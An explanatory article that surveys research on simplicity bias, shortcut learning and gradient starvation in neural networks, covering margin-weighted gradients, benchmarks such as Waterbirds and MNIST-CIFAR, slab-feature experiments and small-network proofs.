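# Simplest-feature reliance and gradient starvation in neural networks

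## Features, labels and what gradient descent responds to

A neural network classifier learns to label inputs, such as photographs of dogs and cats, from examples that are already labeled correctly. Usually, any of several properties of the inputs could be used to predict the label. A network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error, often relies on the property that is easiest to learn and makes little use of the others, even when they are more reliable. The wider tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions or features is called simplicity bias. It often helps, because simple rules tend to carry over to new data of the same kind, but it does harm when the simple rule holds only in the training data. Gradient starvation is one proposed explanation for why networks neglect the other properties.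 Under this explanation, once the easy property classifies most examples correctly, little error remains from which to learn anything else.

Suppose every dog photograph in a training set is bright and every cat photograph is dark. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) uses such a set, made by altering ordinary pet pictures. A network could learn to separate the two classes by average brightness, or by muzzles, ears and whiskers. Either method would give a perfect score on the training photographs. A feature is any property of the input that can be used to predict the label, so brightness and animal shape are both features.

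### Three questions about a feature

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature's predictivity as how well it predicts the label in the training data. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the feature take a value z that tends to have the same sign as y. Predictivity is the probability that the signs match. A predictivity of 0.5 is useless and a predictivity of 1 is perfect. In the altered pet pictures, brightness and shape both have a predictivity of 1.

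Features differ in how easily a network learns them. Hermann and colleagues use the term availability for whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. This definition is nearly circular, because one could recognise an available feature only by the fact that networks use it. To avoid this problem, they choose in advance some changes that ought to affect availability, such as changes to the size of an object in an image, and then check whether these affect which features the network uses. Other researchers measure ease differently. An easy cue is the predictive feature that a given network learns fastest, whatever the reason.

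The pet pictures cannot show whether the feature still predicts the label elsewhere. Someone familiar with cats knows that they do not darken the room, but that knowledge is not in the training set. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) includes a thought experiment that makes the same point, about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every game. A network could learn chess from the book or learn to follow the arrows, and its error on the book's games would be zero in both cases.

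The core feature defines the task and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. A shortcut is an easy cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails to elsewhere. In the pet pictures, shape is the core feature and brightness is the shortcut. Many papers use "spurious feature" to mean a shortcut, while Hermann and colleagues use "shortcut" only for a feature that is more available and less predictive than the core feature within the training data.

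### Logit, margin and the weight of an example

To see why ease should matter at all, one has to look at what a training step does. Take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. For an input x the network computes a single raw score f(x), the logit. The expression 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))) turns this score into a probability for the label +1, so a positive logit amounts to a prediction of +1 and a negative one to a prediction of −1. The margin is the logit multiplied by the true label:

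m = y · f(x)

It is positive when the network is right and large when the network is confidently right. (The same word can also mean the distance from an example to the decision boundary, the surface on which the logit is zero. "Input margin" is a safer name for that distance, since an example can have a large margin and still lie close to the boundary.)

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, depends on an example only through its margin:

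loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and by the chain rule a single example contributes

[1/(1 + exp(m))] · y · ∇f(x)

to that movement, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the parameters. The part y · ∇f(x) is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise this example's margin. The fraction in brackets is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the contribution, and it equals the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label.

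| Margin | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

An example that the network gets badly wrong, with a margin of −4, therefore weighs about 55 times as much as one with a margin of +4. At a margin of 8, an example has almost no weight. But neither the weight nor the loss ever reaches zero, so the margins keep growing throughout training, though more and more slowly. For a small network with one hidden layer and very simple data, Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived that the logit grows roughly as the logarithm of training time.

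This gradual fading comes from cross-entropy and doesn't happen with every loss. The hinge loss, an older alternative, equals 1 − m when the margin m is below 1 and zero when it is above. Under this loss, an example keeps its full weight until its margin reaches 1, and then its weight drops to zero.

The other factor, ∇f(x), matters as much, and a linear model shows how. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs with 300 coordinates. The first coordinate is a shortcut of size 10, whose sign agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The second is the core feature, which has size 1 and predicts the label perfectly because it is the label itself. The remaining 298 are random noise. This construction has a separate number for each of the three questions above, with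 90% for predictivity, 10 for ease and the drop from 90% to 10% for the failure elsewhere.

If all the model's parameters start at zero, every margin is 0, every example has weight 1/2, and each parameter moves in proportion to the average of ½ · y · (its own coordinate). This average is ½ for the core feature and ½ × 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the shortcut. The first step therefore moves the shortcut's parameter eight times as far as the core feature's, even though the shortcut is wrong for one example in ten and the core feature is never wrong. Because the shortcut's coordinate is also ten times as large, its contribution to the logit after that step is eighty times that of the core feature. Gradient descent responds to how strongly a coordinate varies with the label, which depends on both scale and reliability. In a deep network, the equivalent of scale is much harder to determine from the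 data.

### Standard training and its scores

Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), uses gradient descent to minimise the average loss over the training set. Every example has equal weight in the average, so a rare kind of example has little influence on it at the start of training.

The rare examples of most interest are exception examples, in which the easy cue points to the wrong label, such as a dark photograph of a dog. Papers also call them minority, bias-conflicting or leftover examples. If 5% of the pet pictures were exceptions, a classifier that used only brightness would be right 95% of the time, and its average score on similar photographs would hardly show that it relied on brightness.

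Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) sorts examples into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value, and reports the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The groups for the pet pictures would be bright dogs, dark dogs, bright cats and dark cats. The brightness classifier, which averages 95%, has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Computing the measure requires knowing the shortcut and marking it on the test examples, so it helps in studying known shortcuts but is of little use for discovering new ones.

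### The recurring test sets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets, and they differ in ways that affect what a failure on them means.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. A random quarter of the labels are flipped, so a digit's shape can predict its label at most 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and its colour agrees with the label in 80% of one part of the training data, 90% of another part and 10% of the test data. A network with standard training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. The same method reached 73.0% test accuracy on grey images.

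In this dataset, colour is the better predictor of the training labels. Minimising the training error therefore requires the network to rely on colour, and its collapse at test time can be explained without assuming a special preference for easy features.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the background is a shortcut because 95% of the waterbirds in training appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also turned CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits, into a hair-colour task with the labels blond and dark. The shortcut there is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

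Sagawa and colleagues' networks, trained the standard way, averaged 97.3% test accuracy on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but their worst-group accuracies were 60.0% and 41.1%. On the training images, the same networks were at least 99.9% correct in every group, so they had fitted the exception examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Puli and colleagues point out that the bird fully determines the label in Waterbirds, as the hair does in CelebA. Unlike in Colored MNIST, a network could have reached zero loss using the core feature alone, so its reliance on the shortcut needs another explanation.

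Worst-group accuracy under standard training varies widely between experiments. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 60.0%, but only 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data and 21.3% with a strong penalty on large parameters. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, rebuilt the dataset by a similar procedure and measured 73.8%. A remedy that reaches 80% could therefore be a large or small improvement, depending on the baseline used for comparison.

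Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA are still common benchmarks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on all three, and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. It also gives a reason for caution about the scores, since the worst-group accuracy of one earlier method fell by about 34.7% when the mix of examples inside the rare groups changed between training and test.

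The last of the recurring datasets is MNIST-CIFAR, from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Each image combines a handwritten digit with a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. A 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so both halves predict the label. A standard image network that saw only the photographs told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. The dataset is still used as a simple test case, for example in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026).

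The two halves of an MNIST-CIFAR image always indicate the same label in training, so the original set has no exception examples and nothing in it marks either half as the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues use a family of such joined images, which they call Dominoes. They treat the digit in the top half as the shortcut and match it to the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of training images, while the bottom half always matches the label. The bottom half shows a car or truck, a coat or dress, or the digit 7 or 9, so the difficulty of the core feature also varies.

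### Two claims to keep apart

Discussions of these datasets often conflate two claims. The first is that when several features predict the label, the trained network relies on the easiest. The second is that learning the easy feature during training stops the network from learning the others. This second claim comes in stronger and weaker forms, sometimes within a single paper. *Gradient Starvation* states in its opening pages that the network is prevented from learning the remaining features at all, but in its conclusion that it learns them more slowly.

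A network can rely on the easiest feature even when it has learned the others. For example, a pet classifier might have internal detectors for brightness and muzzle shape but give brightness ten times the weight. Its answer would follow brightness whenever the two conflicted, so its answers alone would not distinguish it from a network with no muzzle detector. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that real networks often resemble the one with both detectors.

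The claims therefore need different evidence. Altering the easy cue in the test images and counting the errors is enough to show reliance. Showing that learning one feature stopped the learning of another requires examining what the network represents internally. It also requires a comparison with a network trained on data where the easy cue was weaker or absent, because a hard feature may go unlearned simply because it is hard. The difference also affects how to fix the network, since one that already has a muzzle detector only needs its learned features reweighted, while one without it needs further training.

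## Experiments in which networks use only the simplest feature

Harshay Shah and colleagues built their own datasets for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* because colour, background and animal shape have no agreed measure of difficulty. Without one, a failure on Colored MNIST or Waterbirds cannot show that a network relied on a cue because it was simple. In most of their datasets, every feature predicts the label perfectly, and the features differ only in how complicated a rule is needed to predict the label from them. All the experiments except those on MNIST-CIFAR use lists of numbers, so the experimenters could set the difficulty exactly.

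### Features of known difficulty

An input in these experiments is usually a list of 50 numbers, and each number is one feature. A linear feature lies between −1 and −0.1 when the label is −1, and between 0.1 and 1 when the label is +1. A k-slab feature divides the same range into k separate regions, or slabs, whose labels alternate. The sketch below shows a linear feature and a 5-slab feature. Minus and plus signs mark examples labelled −1 and +1, and each vertical bar is a threshold that a classifier needs to separate them.

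```
value   -1                  0                  +1
linear  ------------------- | +++++++++++++++++++
5-slab  -----  | +++++  | ----- |  +++++ |  -----
```

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, a 5-slab feature needs four and a 7-slab feature needs six. By default, the gaps between neighbouring slabs are equally wide for every feature, so a 5-slab feature is not harder merely because its classes lie closer together. They also adjusted the share of examples in each slab so that both labels have the same variance, which stops a network from distinguishing the labels by how widely their values spread.

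A noisy linear feature is a linear feature in which a chosen fraction of the values are random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 that carry no information about the label. If that fraction is 10%, a classifier using only this feature can reach at most 95% accuracy, because a guess is right half the time on the uninformative values.

Shah and colleagues base most of their argument on two datasets. One combines a linear feature with 49 independent 5-slab features, and the other combines a single 5-slab feature with 49 independent 7-slab features. Because 5-slab features are the complex ones in the first dataset and the simple one in the second, comparing the results can distinguish a general inability to learn 5-slabs from a preference for the simplest feature. Before training, they also rotated the data at random so that no input coordinate represented just one feature.

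### Shuffling one feature at a time

To find out which features a trained network uses, the experimenters break the link between one feature and the label. In each test example, they replace that feature's value with the value from another example picked at random. The feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer predicts the label. They leave the other features and the label unchanged and don't train the network further.

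If a network labels MNIST-CIFAR images by the digit alone, randomly shuffling the digits among the images lowers its accuracy to 50%, because about half of the images then carry a digit that fits their label. Shuffling the photographs instead does not change its accuracy.

Accuracy can miss a small influence from the complex features if that influence rarely changes the network's answer. Shah and colleagues therefore also report the AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how well the logits rank positive examples above negative ones. With equal numbers of both, an AUC of 1.0 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance. Even modest use of the complex features would tend to raise the AUC above 0.5 when the simple feature is useless. They also compare the logits, since the ranking could stay perfect while the network became less confident.

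| Simple feature | Complex features | AUC, simple feature shuffled | AUC, all complex features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 249 5-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | 0.49–0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab | 249 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST digit | CIFAR photograph | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

In the rows with 49 complex features, fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs, which process their input as a sequence, made no measurable use of those features. Shuffling all 49 at once left the distribution of the logits essentially unchanged, so the networks were as confident when the complex features contradicted the simple one as when they agreed with it. A fully connected network 2,000 units wide behaved the same way with 249 complex features and one simple one.

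Networks ignored 5-slabs when a linear feature was available, but relied entirely on a 5-slab when the alternatives were 7-slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the training data, networks trained on the same number of examples used the complex features and reached 100% accuracy. The networks that ignored the complex features were therefore large enough, and had enough data, to learn them.

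The simple feature had therefore interfered with the networks' use of the complex ones. The shuffling test examines only outputs, so it cannot show whether the simple feature also stopped the networks from learning the complex features.

### Digits and photographs

Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on MNIST-CIFAR: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. All four classified the intact images almost perfectly. Shuffling the digits reduced the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53, while shuffling the photographs left it at 1.00. The photographs alone were enough for GoogLeNet to reach 95.4%.

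The result held when the experimenters replaced the digits 0 and 1 with 1 and 4, and then when they replaced cars and trucks with aeroplanes and ships. The AUC with shuffled digits stayed between 0.50 and 0.54, so the photographs had at most a slight influence.

MNIST-CIFAR is closer to ordinary image data than the slabs are, but it is a less clean comparison. Nobody counted the linear pieces that a digit or a truck requires, so the claim that the digit is simpler rests on intuition. The digit is also somewhat more predictive, at least for GoogLeNet, which could not classify the photographs perfectly. Training for accuracy alone could therefore explain some preference for the digit, but not why a network would ignore the photograph altogether.

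### A simple feature that is sometimes useless

In all these datasets a network can ignore the complex features without losing any accuracy on new data of the same kind. To test a case where ignoring them does reduce accuracy, Shah and colleagues paired a noisy linear feature, which allows 95% accuracy, with forty-nine 7-slab features that each predict the label perfectly. They trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples. For each network they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

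The best networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on the test data. Shuffling all the 7-slab features left their accuracy at about 94% to 95%, while shuffling the linear feature reduced it to 50%. The same architectures reached about 100% when trained on data without the linear feature. Including the linear feature, which is right 95% of the time, therefore made the networks less accurate, even though the data still contained all the 7-slab features, which are perfectly predictive.

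Training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. A rule based on the linear feature alone can reach only about 95% on the training set, so the networks must have fitted most of the exception examples in some other way. They almost certainly did not use a general 7-slab rule, because such a rule would also have worked on the test data. Most likely, they memorised these examples from accidental details of the 50 numbers in each one. This is an inference from the accuracies, since the experiment did not examine how the networks fitted individual examples, but the paper's appendix supports it. There, Shah and colleagues describe the networks as overfitting to the noise in the linear feature, and report that stronger weight decay prevented this and left both training and test accuracy at 95%.

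If the inference is right, the result complicates the simplest account of gradient starvation. About 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples have an uninformative linear value, and a threshold at zero misclassifies about 2,000 of them. These examples would have kept contributing substantially to the gradient until the network fitted them. They therefore provided some training signal for learning the 7-slabs, but the networks apparently reduced the remaining error by memorising instead.

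Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds networks showed a similar gap between training and test accuracy on exceptions. However, a waterbird on land has a background that clearly indicates the wrong label, whereas an exception in the slab data has a linear value close to zero, which gives almost no information about the label.

### Changes to the training that did not help

This strong preference persisted when Shah and colleagues changed the training procedure. They trained networks with four activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied inside a network's layers, and three optimisers: plain stochastic gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp. In every combination, the AUC after shuffling the simple feature stayed within about 0.005 of 0.5. Weight penalties, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and making the initial parameters ten times larger or smaller also had no effect.

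The networks still used only the linear feature when the input had just two coordinates, one linear and one 7-slab. So a network can neglect a complex feature even when the input has few dimensions and only one other feature.

The network's starting parameters had some effect on which features it used. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slab features only, until it classified them perfectly. They then replaced one feature that this network did not use with a linear feature and continued training from various mixtures of the network's parameters and random ones. When random parameters made up at least half of the mixture, the trained network relied only on the linear feature. Starting closer to the slab solution preserved some use of the slabs, but much less than before the further training. Even a network that started from the intact slab solution came to use the linear feature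 as well. Shah and colleagues suggest that its loss had not quite reached zero, so some gradient remained.

Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks, helped only when there was no single simplest feature. In one test, all the features were 5-slab features, and the training set was so small that single networks reached only about 75% accuracy. Because the features were equally simple, networks with different random starting points relied on different ones. Combining five networks improved accuracy by roughly 15%, and combining ten improved it by roughly 20%.

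The other test paired 7-slabs with a linear feature that was uninformative in half of the examples, which limits a linear rule to 75% accuracy. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. An ensemble needs members that make different errors, but every network relied on the linear feature and misclassified the same examples. These ensemble tests used only synthetic data. Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, mentions ensembling among the methods that had failed on MNIST-CIFAR, which goes beyond what the original experiments tested.

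Adversarial training seemed a more promising remedy. It alters each input slightly, in whatever way most increases the loss, and trains the network on the altered version. A classifier that relies on many features should withstand larger alterations, so the method should reward using complex features. Shah and colleagues tested this on inputs with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, and made the gaps in the 7-slabs three times as wide relative to the range. The best classifier using only 5-slabs could withstand alterations of size 0.30, and one using all twenty features could withstand about 0.62.

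For alterations up to about 0.25, adversarial training taught the larger networks to classify perfectly by combining more of the simple 5-slabs, but they still ignored the 7-slabs. From 0.30 upwards, where further progress required the 7-slabs, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. The failure at 0.30 might also reflect a general difficulty of optimising against large alterations, which Shah and colleagues mention.

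The evidence from adversarial training on MNIST-CIFAR is less clear. It raised accuracy on altered images from almost zero to 98–99%, and according to the paper's text, the networks still ignored the photographs. But the table gives an accuracy of about 50% after shuffling the photographs, for both standard and adversarially trained networks. Accuracy that low would mean that the networks depended on the photographs, which contradicts all the other MNIST-CIFAR results. The column probably reports accuracy with shuffled digits under the wrong heading. If so, it confirms that the networks needed the digits but does not by itself show that they ignored the photographs.

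### From designed data to other data

Shah and colleagues present the wider significance of their findings as a conjecture. They also note that a failed grid search does not rule out that some version of gradient descent could learn the 7-slabs. Their theorem for a small network covers a still narrower case.

In the published NeurIPS conference reviews of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, one referee objected that one can always construct a dataset on which a learner that prefers simplicity fails. The existence of such a dataset is therefore unsurprising, and the important question is whether real data resemble it. The same referee pointed out that the paper's definition of simplicity cannot be used to measure features that the experimenters did not build themselves. Another suggested that cross-entropy loss might be responsible for the networks' reliance on the simplest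 feature, because earlier work with a modified loss had encouraged networks to learn more than the simplest solution.

The objection about construction is fair as far as it concerns frequency, because slab experiments cannot establish how often a photograph collection contains one very simple feature and many complex ones that predict equally well. It has less force against the finding that networks gave the complex features almost no weight. Before these experiments, one might have expected a network to give the complex features some weight, though less than the simple one.

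Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, tried to study the bias without designed features. Two of them, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli, had also worked on the 2020 paper, so the study is more an extension of that work than an independent check. The researchers looked for a small number of directions in input space that determine the network's output. To test a candidate set, they combined one input's components along those directions with the remaining components of a second input, and checked whether the network responded almost as it did to the first. They then trained a new network on the remaining components alone. If that network also reached high accuracy, the original one had ignored useful information.

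This is close to the shuffling test, except that the experimenters identify the features after training. Morwani and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer meet both conditions on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs. This partly answers the objection about designed data, although Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures. The result does not show that the chosen directions carry the simplest features, as measured by the number of linear pieces, because a network could depend on few directions and still apply a complicated rule to them.

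*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) directly repeats the MNIST-CIFAR experiment with a plain four-layer fully connected network. Yunis replaced every digit with one from the opposite class, which is a harsher test than shuffling. A network that relies only on digits should then get every image wrong, and the error did rise to nearly 100%. Replacing the photographs in the same way did not change the predictions. He also tried Muon, a recent optimiser that gives relatively more of each update to less prominent directions, and the network again learned nothing usable from the photographs.

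Yunis's repetition extends the finding to another architecture and a newer optimiser, but plain fully connected networks classify photographs poorly. When Yunis later forced such networks to rely on the photographs, validation error rose. The digit was therefore a much better predictor than the photograph for his network, so it is less striking that this network ignored the photographs than that GoogLeNet did.

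Work on language-model architectures has produced similar results. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), Peters and colleagues tested Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type of sequence network, on logical functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. One such function was parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even. They found the Transformers' bias toward simplicity so strong that they could construct datasets from which the Transformers failed to learn in the presence of noise. However, these tasks were also artificial.

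It is uncertain how well these measurements apply to large networks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers have applied measures of simplicity bias mainly to simple models and low-dimensional inputs, without validating them on large models. The four image networks in the MNIST-CIFAR experiment are a partial exception, but the experimenters knew in advance which two features to compare.

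Results on the role of activation functions vary. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites earlier work in which untrained networks already preferred simple functions, and in which ReLU, the most common activation function, was critical to that preference. Shah and colleagues found no difference between ReLU and tanh, a smooth S-shaped alternative. Both findings can be true, because an activation function may change how strongly a network favours simple functions in general without changing which feature it uses when one is much simpler than the other, as a linear feature is compared with a 7-slab.

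## What makes a feature easy, and when ease outweighs reliability

The slab experiments ranked features by how many linear pieces each one needs, but this count does not explain why gradient descent favours the simpler feature. Later studies therefore examined what makes a feature fast to learn and how much more reliable a slower feature must be before networks use it instead.

### Proofs for small networks

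*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* includes a theorem about a simplified dataset with d input coordinates. The first coordinate is linear and equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a 3-slab, which is 0 for one label and either −1 or +1 for the other. Either one alone predicts the label perfectly, and the remaining d − 2 are random noise.

The network has one hidden layer of k units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The output weights stay fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and gradient descent on the hinge loss changes only the input weights. For hidden unit j, let w₁ⱼ be the weight on the linear coordinate and w₂ⱼ the weight on the 3-slab. Both start as random numbers of typical size 1/(√(dk) · log² d). After a number of steps that does not grow with d, and with probability close to 1,

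|w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k and |w₂ⱼ| ≤ C/(√(dk) · log d)

where C is a constant. The linear weight is then larger than the slab weight by a factor of at least the order of √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000. The slab weight has hardly moved from its starting size, yet the network already classifies almost all new examples correctly.

The proof depends on the product of the label and the coordinate, as Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. For the linear coordinate this product is always 1, so every example pushes the weight in the same direction. For the 3-slab coordinate it is 0 for one label and a mixture of +1 and −1 for the other, so the pushes largely cancel. A ReLU unit could disrupt this cancellation, because it passes on a gradient only for inputs that activate it. But at the start of training, the many noise coordinates mostly determine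 which inputs activate the unit, so the pushes still largely cancel.

The value 2/√k gives a margin of about 1, because about half of the k units respond to each label and each adds (1/√k) · (2/√k). The theorem therefore covers training until roughly the point where the hinge loss gradient reaches zero. Under cross-entropy some gradient would remain, and the theorem does not show whether the slab weight would eventually grow.

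Morwani and colleagues analyzed the end of training under cross-entropy for a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units, whose weights can move far from their starting values. In their data, the coordinates are independent of one another given the label. Exactly one coordinate, the linear one, separates the labels with a single threshold. At least one other coordinate also separates them, but only with a more complicated rule. They proved that if training converges and certain technical conditions hold, every unit in the final network responds only to the linear coordinate, however many nonlinear coordinates the data contain.

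Their proof uses an earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach (2020), which shows that such a network converges to the solution with the largest worst-case margin for a fixed total size of the weights. The network relies on the linear coordinate because it yields more margin for the same weight. But the assumptions give this coordinate a larger scale as well as a simpler boundary. Its values for the two labels lie at least 2 apart, while on each nonlinear coordinate the labels come within 1 of each other. A companion theorem for the kernel regime, the very wide limit in which the output is nearly linear in the parameters, likewise requires linear values of at least 7 beside nonlinear values of 0 and ±1. Shah and colleagues state that their own result holds even when the gap between the labels is much smaller on the linear coordinate than on the slab.

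Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied simplicity bias without requiring that a straight boundary separate the labels. Their two-layer networks start with very small weights and are trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that the hidden units line up early in training along a few directions that do not depend on how many units there are. They also showed that the bias grows stronger later in training for data with an XOR-like pattern, in which the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, so neither coordinate is informative alone. This second result relies on an assumption about how a network with four units converges.

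Morwani and colleagues measured a similar late narrowing. They trained a network with one hidden layer on the outputs of a pretrained image network. The effective rank of its first-layer weights, roughly the number of input directions they use, fell sharply towards the end of training. From their own results, Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that features from the middle of training may work better when conditions change, and they report image experiments that support this.

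### Several meanings of "easy"

These proofs combine at least two ideas of ease, and the wider literature uses more.

| Meaning of "easy" | Example of an easy feature | Work that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple boundary | A coordinate that needs one threshold, beside one that needs six | Shah and colleagues |
| Frequent in the data | A cue present in most examples, beside one present in few | Tachet des Combes and colleagues |
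| Large scale | A coordinate of size 10, beside one of size 1 | Puli and colleagues; Hermann and colleagues |
| Large area or strong contrast | A background that fills most of the picture, beside a small bird | Hermann and colleagues |

A feature can be easy in one sense and hard in another. If the linear coordinate in the 3-slab theorem were a thousand times smaller, it would still need only one threshold, but the first gradient step on its weight would be a thousand times smaller. In the slab experiments, all features covered the same range of values, which largely rules out scale as the reason some were easier and leaves boundary shape as the explanation. In the linear example from Puli and colleagues, both features have the simplest possible boundary, and only scale makes the shortcut easier.

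Another way to measure a feature's ease is to test how accurately a linear classifier can read it from the untrained network. Hermann and colleagues report that, in a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen, networks given two equally predictive image features usually represented the one that scored higher on this test. The measure applies to features without a known formula, but it depends on the network's architecture as well as the feature.

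*Gradient Starvation* ranks features by a single measure of strength, an eigenvalue of a matrix built from labels and gradients. Hermann and colleagues object that this measure combines ease and reliability, so researchers cannot use it to study the tradeoff a network makes between them.

### Varying reliability and ease separately

To measure that trade-off, Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. For an example with label y, each number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean y · μ and variance 1. The value of μ sets the feature's predictivity, with 1.28 giving 90% and 1.04 giving 85%. Within each label, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

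The experimenters then placed both numbers in a 100-dimensional input x:

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and the amplification factors α_s and α_c set how large each feature is. Multiplying a feature by 64 does not change its relation to the label, so amplification changes availability but not predictivity. In another experiment, the researchers changed availability by passing the core feature through layers of a random nonlinear network, which makes the feature harder to extract but does not destroy it.

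Some use of the shortcut is statistically sensible, because it carries information that the core feature lacks. The comparison is therefore with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which gives the best possible classifier for these bell curves. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, for instance, the ideal rule weights the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut. To compare a network with this ideal, the experimenters evaluated both on a regular grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. With predictions ŷ written as +1 or −1, their measure is

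reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z_c)|

Reliance equals +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

The standard network in these experiments had eight hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and 3,200 training examples. When both features were 90% predictive, the network relied more on the amplified feature. With enough amplification, it relied mainly on the shortcut even when the core feature was more predictive. One trained network that Hermann and colleagues show in detail had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The pattern also appeared when they changed the correlation between the features to 0.4 or 0.8.

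The bias grew as the experimenters added layers, in a comparison where the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and an amplification 64 times that of the core feature. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were also more biased than purely linear networks of the same shape, and a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias. Burying the core feature under nonlinear layers had a similar effect to amplifying the shortcut.

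The small bias of linear networks is compatible with the example from Puli and colleagues, in which the first training step favours the large shortcut eightyfold in a linear model. That calculation covers only the first step, whereas Hermann and colleagues measured networks after 100 passes through the data. They also trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. In a linear model, the weights that minimise squared error compensate for any rescaling of the inputs, so scale affects how quickly the model learns each feature but not the solution it finally reaches. The nonlinear networks were biased under the same squared error, so cross-entropy cannot be the only cause of such biases.

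### Size and background in images

Hermann and colleagues drew the same two numbers as a circle and a square, with each shape's colour giving the value of its feature. They varied the area of the circle, which carried the shortcut, from one to five times that of the square. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle when it was larger. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even when the square was more predictive. An object's area alone can therefore make its colour more available, which may help to explain why networks often rely on backgrounds rather than smaller foreground objects.

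To test this on photographs, the researchers built versions of Waterbirds in which the bird had a predictivity of 99% and the predictivity of the background varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier, so predictivity alone cannot explain the reliance on backgrounds. To find out what else was responsible, the researchers altered the pictures directly. Networks classified more birds correctly when the bird was larger, or when the background was grey, partly missing, noisy or stripped of fine detail. The alterations also changed the accuracy of a classifier trained on top of a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, although pretraining reduced the reliance on backgrounds.

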